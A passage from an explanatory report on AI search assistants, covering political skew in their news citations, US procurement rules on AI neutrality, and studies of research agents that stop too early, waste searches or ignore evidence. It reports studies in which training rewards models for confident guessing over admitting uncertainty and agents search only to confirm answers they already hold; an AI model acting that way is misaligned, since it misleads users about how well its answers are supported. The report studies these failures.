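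Yang describes the results as a "pronounced liberal bias". Left-leaning outlets received far more citations than right-leaning ones, from about 20 times as many in Perplexity's models to nearly 50 times as many in OpenAI's. But between 73% and 85% of citations went to outlets that Yang classes as centrist. The classification is based on the registered party of the American Twitter users who shared each outlet's links. By this measure, the New York Times and CNN are centrist, which many conservatives would dispute, while Le Monde, El País and the Russian news site RBC are left-leaning. Those three account for more than a quarter of OpenAI's citations to left-leaning outlets, and the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme accounts for another twentieth. So the left-leaning category probably includes too few mainstream American outlets, and it also includes some outlets that have little to do with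 the American left.

Yang couldn't see which pages the systems had retrieved but not used, and says that the study can't identify the causes of the skew. Several earlier audits found that Google's ordinary search results also lean left, so some of the skew may come from the search engine.

In 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets had a statistically significant association with which answer users voted for. Users tended to vote for longer answers. They may not mind the mix of sources, or they may not have looked at the links. Either way, a company that trains its models on such votes would get little pressure from users to change the mix.

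Later studies cover more countries and give a less uniform picture. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 to compare Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results. The Overviews cited fewer left-leaning outlets and more centrist and right-leaning ones. This is compatible with Yang's finding, because Yang measured citations against a fixed scale rather than against another search product. If Google's ordinary results lean left, an assistant can lean left on the scale and still be to the right of those results. Aral and colleagues also found that the Overviews cited more sources with low credibility, though they had ratings for only about a fifth of the websites. Xu and colleagues, who used a different rating, did not find this.

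In Iceland, the lean was to the right instead. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compared an AI information service's citations with a national survey of news audiences. Of the 153 citations to outlets in the survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the service never cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source. It is unclear whether the model passed over RÚV or the search never returned it. In a country with so few news outlets, a few missing websites can change the political balance of the citations a lot.

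Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, cited by Yang, asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. In all of them, Copilot relied mainly on English-language sources from Britain and the United States. For a Taiwanese voter, this may matter more than where those outlets fall on the American left-right spectrum.

Citation counts may also miss part of what people see in political searches. In Australia, the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports on an audit of more than 17,000 Google results from 2025. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview. The Overviews on political issues were the most detailed but often lacked prominent links beside their explanations, so readers couldn't easily tell which outlet a statement came from.

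### What a neutral selection would be

Whether any of these results counts as bias depends on what the assistant should have cited. Suppose a search returns 24 articles about a new tax: 12 from left-leaning outlets, 6 from centrist ones and 6 from right-leaning ones. A rating service judges the outlets reliable for 6 of the left-leaning articles, 5 of the centrist ones and 1 of the right-leaning ones. If the assistant has to choose 12 articles to cite, four reasonable standards for choosing them give four different selections.

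| Standard | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The mix available | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Rated reliability | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The trust of a user who distrusts left-leaning outlets | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With equal shares, nobody needs to judge which outlets are good, but somebody still has to decide which are left, centre and right, and small differences can matter. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) classed outlets as left-leaning if they scored below −3.5 on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, which put NBC News on the left with a score of −3.6. Equal shares also work badly for factual questions. If one side's outlets are wrong about what the tax law says, the user gains nothing from hearing them as often as the others.

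Following the available mix avoids adding any preference to what the search returned, but it passes on every bias in the index and rewards whoever publishes the most pages. In the AllSides experiment, the available mix was one article from each side, so a model that departed from this standard also departed from equal shares.

Choosing sources that users already trust respects their judgement, and Khan and colleagues suggest letting people adjust or override an assistant's source preferences. But users may then never see a report that would change their minds. Someone who asks what the new tax will cost them presumably wants the right figure, even if it comes from a newspaper they dislike.

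If the assistant should serve the intention behind a request, the right standard for choosing sources depends on the question. For a factual question, reliability should count most. If the user asks what conservatives think of the tax, an assistant that cites mostly left-leaning newspapers has failed, however reliable they are. When people disagree about values rather than facts, such as whether the tax is fair, reliability ratings offer little guidance and a balanced selection makes more sense.

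### Do the ratings explain the skew, or share it?

Reliability ratings are central to the political dispute because they correlate with political leaning. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* lists quality scores of 0.88 for CBS News, 0.84 for NBC News and 0.53 for Fox News. A model that chose outlets purely by such scores would rarely choose Fox News, and it would look politically biased even though it ignored political leaning.

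Several findings fit this explanation. In Yang's audit, around nine in ten of the systems' rated news citations were to high-quality outlets, and the systems mostly cited centrist outlets, which a partisan selection would not do. The quality ratings Yang used combine several sources, including lists by professional fact-checkers and academic researchers, so they don't depend on one organisation's opinion. The models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured institutions over individuals when the sources were fictional and had no known politics, so models apply some general idea of credibility. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that OpenAI's search models tended to cite sources that were both left-leaning and highly credible by existing ratings. The most common combination of ratings, a perfect reliability score and a leaning of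 −0.3, was that of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Yang used the same leaning scale but set the boundary for left-leaning outlets at −0.33, so PolitiFact is centrist by Yang's definition.

The opposing argument is that the ratings are themselves slanted. People decide which errors to look for and how heavily to penalise them. If most of those people share a political outlook, they may forgive one side's mistakes more easily. Several rating services can also agree because their staff have similar views. Some audits, including the one by Aral and colleagues, take both leaning and credibility ratings from the same organisation, so an error in its judgement can affect both measures. The models' agreement with the ratings is weak evidence that the ratings are right, because the models were probably trained on those ratings and on many articles based on them.

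Researchers who use the ratings know about this objection but haven't really answered it. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025), a study of search results about LGBTIQ+ topics, found that right-leaning content tended to receive lower scores from the rating company NewsGuard. It acknowledges that labelling bias is a tempting explanation, and replies that NewsGuard's database is one of the most extensive and detailed available, but an extensive database could still be slanted.

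A model that passes over a good article because of the outlet's name fails its user in that case, even if the outlet's low rating is fair on average. But an outlet's record is useful evidence when the model can't check an article's claims, so a preference for some names in the label swaps doesn't prove political bias.

Better evidence would come from having fact-checkers verify individual articles without knowing who published them. If models still favoured left-leaning outlets over right-leaning ones whose articles had proved equally accurate, reliability could not explain the difference. It would be easier to check whether models also mark down left-leaning outlets with poor ratings. On the present evidence, reliability probably explains a good part of the skew, since models consistently favour centrist and highly rated outlets, but how much it leaves unexplained is unknown.

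### The US government's neutrality rules

The US government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 set two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

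*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions for federal agencies. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply a description of the model, an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users and a way to report violations. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, the system prompt or features that make the model cite its sources. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

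Agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its contracting staff in May. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for both principles on 20 October and told them that compliance was mandatory.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has softened the wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", to which several commenters had objected, and removes the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological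 content", and it can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

These rules apply to what the government buys, so they don't directly protect members of the public who use ChatGPT. The budget office's memo also sets no standard for the mix of sources. If a vendor's model rarely cites right-leaning outlets, the vendor could point to reliability ratings and defend the pattern as truth-seeking, while a critic could say it breaches neutrality.

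The executive order's ban covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally. A latent source preference that arose by accident in training would seem to fall outside it, even if its effect on users were the same. The General Services Administration's tests examine a model's outputs, so they could detect such a preference even if nobody intended it. The government would have to choose a baseline for those tests, and its published rules so far don't name one.

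## When is shallow or badly sourced research a limit of ability?

An assistant with no preference for any source could still give the homeowner three sales pages because it can't do better. It may fail to find the independent tests, or fail to see that a test is better evidence than a retailer's "buying guide". It may be unable to tell that three pages aren't enough. Or it may have too few searches, too little room for text or no access to the pages it needs.

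A shallow answer doesn't establish any of these limits, because the assistant might do better if asked. The useful evidence comes from cases where somebody asked for thorough work and gave the assistant what it needed to do it.

### Missing evidence and misjudging it

Missed evidence is easiest to study in a closed collection that certainly contains it. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents copies of real software projects and asked them to update the user documentation where a change required it. The agents couldn't use the internet, but the project files and the description of the change contained what they needed. The best agent scored 47.3 out of 100. In a separate audit of 1,267 submissions, agents missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions in 33.1% of cases. In 30.1%, they edited the first page that looked relevant and left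 other affected pages out of date. Only 6.1% of submissions contained fabricated content, so most of the bad work would have looked sensible to a reader.

Even here, it is hard to separate failing to find something from giving up too soon. The same paper describes the 33.1% as agents that stopped before they found the decisive evidence. An agent that stopped after four files might well have found that evidence in a fifth if it had kept reading. In the heat pump case, an auditor could give the assistant the field study it missed and ask again. If the answer improves, the assistant can use good evidence, and the fault was in its search.

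Judging the quality of a page is a separate skill. Allaham and Diakopoulos (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, about 16% appeared to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, because Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text.

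This doesn't show that the four engines are unable to recognise such pages. Nobody had told them to avoid AI-written text, and some of it may be accurate. Most of the pages would be hard to recognise, since Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of those flagged and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them. But 28 of the flagged pages came from a site whose homepage calls it an "AI-powered research tool" and says that "Accuracy is hard". An assistant needs no special skill to read that homepage and treat it as a reason to check the claims on the site's pages.

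### Knowing when the evidence is enough

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated medical interviews to test how well a model decides when to stop gathering information. One model questions a simulated patient. After each answer, a second model decides whether to continue or to pass the conversation to a third model for a diagnosis. The third model has to guess if the questions stop too early, but stopping too late wastes questions and adds details that can mislead it.

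The second model was a small one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion parameters. Before any further training, it rarely chose to stop, no matter how much the patient had revealed. Ordinary training on examples of good stopping taught it to stop once the conversation got long, regardless of what the patient had said.

CaRT, the researchers' own method, trains the model on pairs of conversations instead. To make each pair, they found an exchange that sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis and replaced it with a less useful one, so that the chance fell below 30%. They labelled the original conversation "stop" and the altered one "continue". Both have the same number of exchanges and differ only in the last, so the model can't get the label right by counting exchanges. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each label.

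On a test of whether a conversation contained enough information, the original model was right 57% of the time and the model trained on pairs was right 85% of the time. Adding the written reasons lowered accuracy to 66% but made the model's stopping steadier over the course of a conversation. A model that never stopped would score about 50% on this test, so the original model's 57% could reflect a fixed habit rather than an inability. However, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity was right about new conversations only 58% of the time. This suggests the model was not detecting the difference, although the classifier was tested on only about 30 conversations. If so, the failure was a capability limit in the strict sense, but it occurred in a very small model and further training largely removed it.

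In longer research, an AI can go wrong well before its final answer. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) uses the term "premature commitment" for accepting a claim, rejecting an alternative or drafting a conclusion before there is enough evidence. Later searches then build on the mistake. For example, if a homeowner's assistant decides early that the question is about efficiency ratings, it will mostly search for those.

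They measured this as the share of accepted commitments that evidence from later in the same run contradicted. For GPT-4o in Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent, the share was 31.7%. The researchers also ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started the agent from one of them. The share was 24.0% when the agent started from the most plausible belief and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible, so its later reading didn't make up for a bad first guess.

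DeepRewind is a control layer that records which conclusions depend on which evidence. Before the agent commits to a claim, a separate call to GPT-4o estimates how hard the commitment would be to undo and whether later evidence would probably expose a mistake. The layer blocks risky commitments, and if contrary evidence turns up later, it withdraws the conclusion and whatever depended on it. This cut premature commitments by 59.1% and increased running time by about 14%. When the agent started from the least plausible belief, the share of premature commitments fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. But the measure counts only mistakes that the agent's own later searches expose, so an agent that stopped searching would score well on it.

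Stronger models also settle too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

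One agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it settled on the first method after about five hours, when early tests looked positive. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and never changed its overall direction in the remaining 110 hours. Both finished with more than half the money unspent.

The researchers had seen this in pilot runs and had told the agents to explore for longer, but that didn't help. A second AI could waive the 48-hour minimum, which weakened the instruction. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which is a failure to judge sources.

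Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the task. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments contradicted them. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or stuck to an early belief. With two papers and five runs, including the pilots and a later repeat, the study can't show which explanation is right.

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5.5 to improve a model of how much land wildfires burn. The agent tended to settle on the first mechanism it could defend, after one shallow pass, and an extra paragraph in the prompt didn't change that. They then added an outside control loop, in which an AI judge examined the evidence when the agent stopped and the loop could send it back to work. In one run, this forced the agent to try combinations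 it had skipped, although it still kept the original fire model. In another, the loop blocked the agent from stopping at an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

GPT-5.5 stopped too soon as a researcher, but as the judge it recognised that the work was unfinished. The evidence comes from only a few runs, but this looks more like a failure to apply an ability at the right moment than a pure inability to recognise insufficient evidence. Training may have rewarded that habit.

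### Budget, context and access

A skilled model can also lack the means to research well, such as enough searches. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model trained for long research tasks, which its developers allowed between 1 and 15 tool calls per question. Performance typically levelled off at about five calls, with occasional gains up to ten. If other assistants behave similarly, a cap of one search would noticeably weaken the homeowner's answer, while raising a cap from 10 to 15 would barely improve it.

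The homeowner can't tell a cap like this from a weak model, because both produce a thin answer. Raising the cap and asking again tests which one is the cause. The cap is a capability limit only in the sense that the assistant can't exceed it. The deployer usually chose it, often to save money, and could raise it, so the responsibility lies with whoever set it.

Raising an agent's budget sometimes won't help, because managing a budget is also an ability. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were poor at it. Their Claude agents could check their remaining time and money at any point, but still left most of the money unspent. When the researchers repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

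A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. Long research fills the context with search results and drafts, so software has to summarise or drop older material. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the Claude agents' behaviour partly to such summarising, because the agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them. A homeowner's remark about a draughty house could be lost in the same way.

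Lack of access is the most rigid of these limits, because effort can't overcome it. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that writes briefings for sales teams, which was tested on ten customers. The share of its answers rated highly useful for action rose from 72% with public web search alone to 82% when the same model could also use the company's internal records. Gemini's apparent inability to cite Consumer Reports is the same kind of limit.

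### Ten runs of the same question

Asking the same question many times gives another clue to the cause. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the systematic part, meaning how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is the inconsistent part, meaning how much the answers scatter around their own average. If error is the average squared distance from the right answer, then:

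error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the homeowner's question calls for three links, one to a seller's page with the specifications and two to independent pages. An auditor asks two assistants the question ten times each and counts the sellers' pages in each answer.

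| | Sellers' pages in the ten runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0% |
| Assistant B | 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 2.10 | 88% |

Assistant B's average is half a page too high, so its bias² is 0.25, and the remaining 1.85 is scatter. When ten runs vary this much, their average could easily be off by half a page by chance.

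Assistant B cited at least two independent pages in five of its ten runs, so it can find them. Inconsistency is a likelier explanation for its results than a steady aim of promoting sellers, because four runs cited no sellers. The homeowner could reduce this inconsistency by combining several answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged repeated answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

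However, the inconsistency may come from the search engine rather than the model. *DR Tulu* reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query within a short interval. An auditor can remove this cause by saving one set of search results and giving it to the model in every run.

What the auditor counts also matters. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports on a commercial research agent given the same prompt ten times. For a typical pair of reports, only about 1% of the pages cited in either appeared in both. The overlap in the organisations and other entities they mentioned was about 12%. Measured by overlap, the agent is extremely inconsistent. But an assistant could cite three new sellers' pages in each run, and so have no overlap in its citations, while making assistant A's mistake every time.

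Assistant A's record doesn't prove that the assistant has a goal, though the record looks more sinister, because any of the five possible causes of the homeowner's answer could produce it. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a broken model that gives the same output to every question has no variance. He argues that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from what a system tends to pursue.

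Ten identical results also leave some doubt that assistant A is unable to find independent pages. If it found an independent page in 25% of runs, it would still miss in all ten about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 runs per question.

Their main finding is that variance makes up a larger share of the error when models reason for longer or take more actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest ones.

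A forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. The experiments don't rule this out. They also used models that are now more than a year old and tasks with well-defined right answers. Web research involves many actions, so one would expect a lot of inconsistency there, but inconsistency doesn't explain a target like "three links, one from a seller", which somebody has to choose.

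A high variance also doesn't identify which ability failed. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, distinguishes losing track of information during a long run from never looking for it. It suggests a test for each but doesn't run them. The auditor could repeat the remark about the draughty house just before the assistant makes its recommendation. If that fixes the answer, the assistant had lost the information. The auditor could also prompt the assistant to ask for whatever it is missing, and if that fixes the answer, the assistant hadn't thought to look.

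### If a better scaffold fixes it, was it a limit?

A model's scaffold is the software that runs its tools, manages its context and controls when the model is called again. Improving the scaffold without changing the model reduces many apparent limits, so it can be premature to conclude that a model can't do thorough research.

When Choubey and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a plain search tool, only 3% of the answers in its sales briefings were highly useful. The same model reached 72% in their scaffold, which makes the agent write down what would count as sufficient evidence before it starts each step. Anyone who had tested only the plain version would have badly underestimated the model. The scaffold also changes how the system plans and shares information, so the written criteria don't account for all of the improvement. On a public benchmark of research reports, a simpler version of the scaffold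 raised GPT-4.1's score from 29 to 47 but GPT-5.1's only from 52 to 53.

Other results suggest that some limits come from the model itself. In Abaskohi and colleagues' tests on one benchmark, adding the control layer raised the share of expected findings that GPT-4o recovered from 16.2% to 19.6%. GPT-5.4 recovered 36.5% without the layer and 40.3% with it. Changing the model helped far more than adding the layer, and the best combination still missed most of the findings. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, with limited success, and nearly all the failures recurred when they used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This makes a scaffold problem less likely, though a different scaffold might still work.

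It therefore makes sense to attribute a limit to a particular combination of model, scaffold, budget and index. The homeowner can't add a control loop to a finished product, so the product's limit is real for them even if the model could do better in another setup. But once the company knows of an affordable scaffold that fixes the problem, it can no longer blame the model for the thin answers.

If a different prompt is enough to fix the research, the assistant already had the ability to do it. For example, if the homeowner replies "now find tests by people who don't sell heat pumps" and the assistant finds a good one, it could have done so the first time but by default didn't.

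## Does training reward shallow research and premature confidence?

If an assistant stops at three heat-pump sales pages by default but finds independent tests when pressed, it may have learned in training to stop early. Training did not encourage care if a quick answer from three pages earned as much reward as a careful one.

Training can also make agents search too much, as happens when researchers reward small search agents only for correct answers. If the researchers then subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each search, the agents skip searches they need.

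### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. For example, a model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from giving it and 0 from saying "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes two hypothetical models that are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The guesser scores higher, so a developer who chooses between them by score will choose the guesser.

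Their remedy is to make errors cost something. The test sets a confidence threshold, t, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that answers with confidence p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, so that the model knows when to hold back. Some exams for people already announce such penalties, including entrance exams in India.

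"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Those tests favour guessing over admitting uncertainty, though this doesn't prove that any particular model guesses because of them. Pretraining also contributes to wrong answers. According to the paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

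Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive. If a search fails to settle the question, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess.

### Adding the price of a search

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule can be extended to decide when a model should search again, though they don't work out that decision themselves. In an example with invented numbers, a homeowner asks which of two heat pumps is quieter, and the assistant is 60% sure. One more search would make it 90% sure, but would take time and money worth 0.4 points.

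| Choice | Right-or-wrong scoring | An error costs 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Search, then answer | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, the assistant does best to stop and answer. When errors cost 3 points, it does best to search.

The number of points deducted for searching matters as much as the penalty for a wrong answer. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the search adds 0.3 to the expected score, so it is worthwhile if the deduction is below 0.3. With the penalty, the search replaces an "I don't know" worth 0 with an answer worth 0.6, so it is worthwhile if the deduction is below 0.6. With no deduction, searching raises the expected score under both rules, and under right-or-wrong scoring any gain in accuracy, however small, is enough to make it worthwhile.

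Right-or-wrong scoring therefore rewards shallow research only when searching adds too little accuracy for the effort it takes. The example also assumes that the assistant can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right and how much a search would help, but real models' estimates are often wrong.

### Free searches and priced searches

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with and without a penalty for searching. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the agent was searching on almost every question by the 50th training step, even when it could have answered from memory. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, reaching about half.

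This fits the example with unpenalized searches. An extra search sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one and never reduced the agent's reward, so nothing in training discouraged useless searches.

The researchers then applied a fixed penalty for searching. The agent searched far less, apparently skipping many searches that it needed. Its accuracy fell below that of the agent that searched without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

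A fixed penalty per search is the same for a vital search and a pointless one. It also can't adjust as the agent learns to answer more questions without searching. The agent could answer 12.7% of the questions that way at step 100 and 24.3% by step 300.

Tang and colleagues' own method, SAAS, checks whether searching helps with each question. During training, the current version of the model attempts the question several times with search switched off and several times with it on. The price then depends on the results:

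- If at least two attempts without search are correct, the model can probably answer from memory, so every search costs reward.
- If every attempt without search fails but at least one with search succeeds, the question needs searching. The fewest searches in any correct attempt become a free allowance, and only searches beyond it cost reward.
- If the results fit neither pattern, searches are free.

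Suppose all the attempts without search fail, and three attempts with search succeed after two, three and five searches. SAAS then allows two searches without penalty, so it penalizes these three attempts for zero, one and three searches. It never penalizes searches in attempts that end in a wrong answer, so the agent gains nothing by searching less in those attempts. SAAS also starts penalizing searches only once accuracy has stopped improving, which gives the agent time to learn how to search. When the researchers skipped this penalty-free stage, the average accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters dropped from 45.8% to 40.9%.

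With that 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS answered 45.8% of questions correctly, using 1.13 searches per question. HiPRAG, an earlier method that rewards individual research steps, answered 43.6% correctly with 1.89 searches per question. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS used fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG but was about one percentage point less accurate.

SAAS's definition of a redundant search suits trivia better than advice. If one attempt happens to find the right answer after a single search, SAAS penalizes every correct attempt that consults a second source. In the homeowner's case, that second source might be the only one that doesn't sell heat pumps.

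A correct answer may also be a lucky guess, as Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) point out in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*. They reward an agent for how reliable each intermediate conclusion seems. To estimate reliability, they have the model write the conclusion several times and measure how predictable its wording is, because predictable conclusions had been right more often. They also reward a search if the conclusion seems more reliable with the results than without them.

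Compared with HiPRAG, this cut searches by 20.9% on questions that need one fact and raised them by 6.6% on questions that combine several. Average accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.3%. So the agent shifted its effort towards harder questions, which it can't learn to do from a fixed penalty per search. However, a model can be confidently and predictably wrong, and a hundred sellers repeating the same claim might well make its conclusion more predictable even if the claim is false.

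### Do agents use what they find?

An agent can search many times and still answer without good evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark for examining this. Experts labelled the steps in 190 records of agents answering questions, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied the same labels to 28,493 records. Evidence counted as good if it was clear and sufficient to answer the question.

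All the agents used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four had gone through reinforcement learning for search, and the others were the original model with and without worked examples in its prompt.

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but didn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Original model with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

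Reinforcement learning made these agents less likely to answer prematurely, which suggests it didn't simply reward haste. Part of the improvement came from a general reluctance to answer, since the agents also held back more often when they had good evidence. A combined measure of both mistakes, on which 0 is perfect, improved only from 0.329 to 0.309.

The four agents also differed a lot. Search-R1 answered without good evidence in 22.6% of runs and failed to answer despite good evidence in 18.7%. For DeepResearcher, the figures were 46.1% and 4.8%. Both were rewarded mainly for correct final answers, so similar rewards can produce quite different behavior.

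The trained agents were right only 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence, and 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence. This illustrates Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong scoring, under which even an 8.4% chance of being right scores better on average than not answering.

In their work on documentation agents, Liu and colleagues quote a much higher figure from SeekBench, saying that the trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of runs. This figure comes from an appendix to the same 2025 paper, which doesn't explain how it fits with the 35.3%. They could both be right if the 76.5% counts only runs that ended in an answer, and a little under half of all runs did (0.353 divided by 0.765 is 0.46). The 35.3% is the better figure to use, because the paper defines what it counts.

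The trained agents' reasoning was no better grounded in evidence. For the original model with examples in its prompt, the search results supported 27% of the reasoning steps, a higher share than for any of the four trained agents. For Search-R1, the share was about 8%. These scores are harsh because the labelling rules treat a step that merely plans the next search as ungrounded, so an agent that writes down many plans will score badly even if it never misstates a fact. Still, some of the failures were real. One agent had to find out who won the first celebrity edition of Big Brother and retrieved a passage naming Jack Dee. It ignored the passage, ran more searches and then answered "Jack Dee", which earns full marks under a reward based on the final answer.

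Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, describe a related habit in which an agent forms an answer from memory and then searches mainly to confirm it. If the memory happens to be right, the agent earns full reward, and training strengthens the habit. A homeowner's assistant that associates one brand with reliability could search for that brand's pump and treat the maker's own page as confirmation.

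To discourage this, they measure whether the search results influence what the agent does next. They calculate how likely the model was to write its next step with the results visible, and again with the results hidden. If the two probabilities are equal, the results made no difference. The larger the difference in favour of seeing them, the greater the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the effects were:

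| What the reward measures | Use of evidence that supports the answer | Use of irrelevant evidence | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Influence of search results | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

When training rewarded the agent only for being influenced by what it retrieved, it learned to react to any retrieved text, relevant or not. It became selective only when training also rewarded correct answers. But developers need to know the correct answer to reward it, and they often don't when a question asks for advice. In those cases, the agent could be rewarded for letting a seller's page change its answer.

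Searching may itself make an agent overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) contrasts search with running code. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine returns results whether or not they answer the question. An agent can then believe it has checked a claim when it has only searched for it. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to correct this, because an agent that retrieved three useless pages and guessed right gets the same reward as one that found proof of its answer.

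### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

If models guess because they get no reward for admitting doubt, one fix is to reward them for admitting it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models, IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen, which answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams without a search engine. The models gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 point for a wrong one, and received a reward, r, for "I don't know", which the researchers varied.

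The expected score from answering with confidence p is 2p − 1 points, so answering is the better choice when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. The second column below is calculated from this formula, and the others give the results after training.

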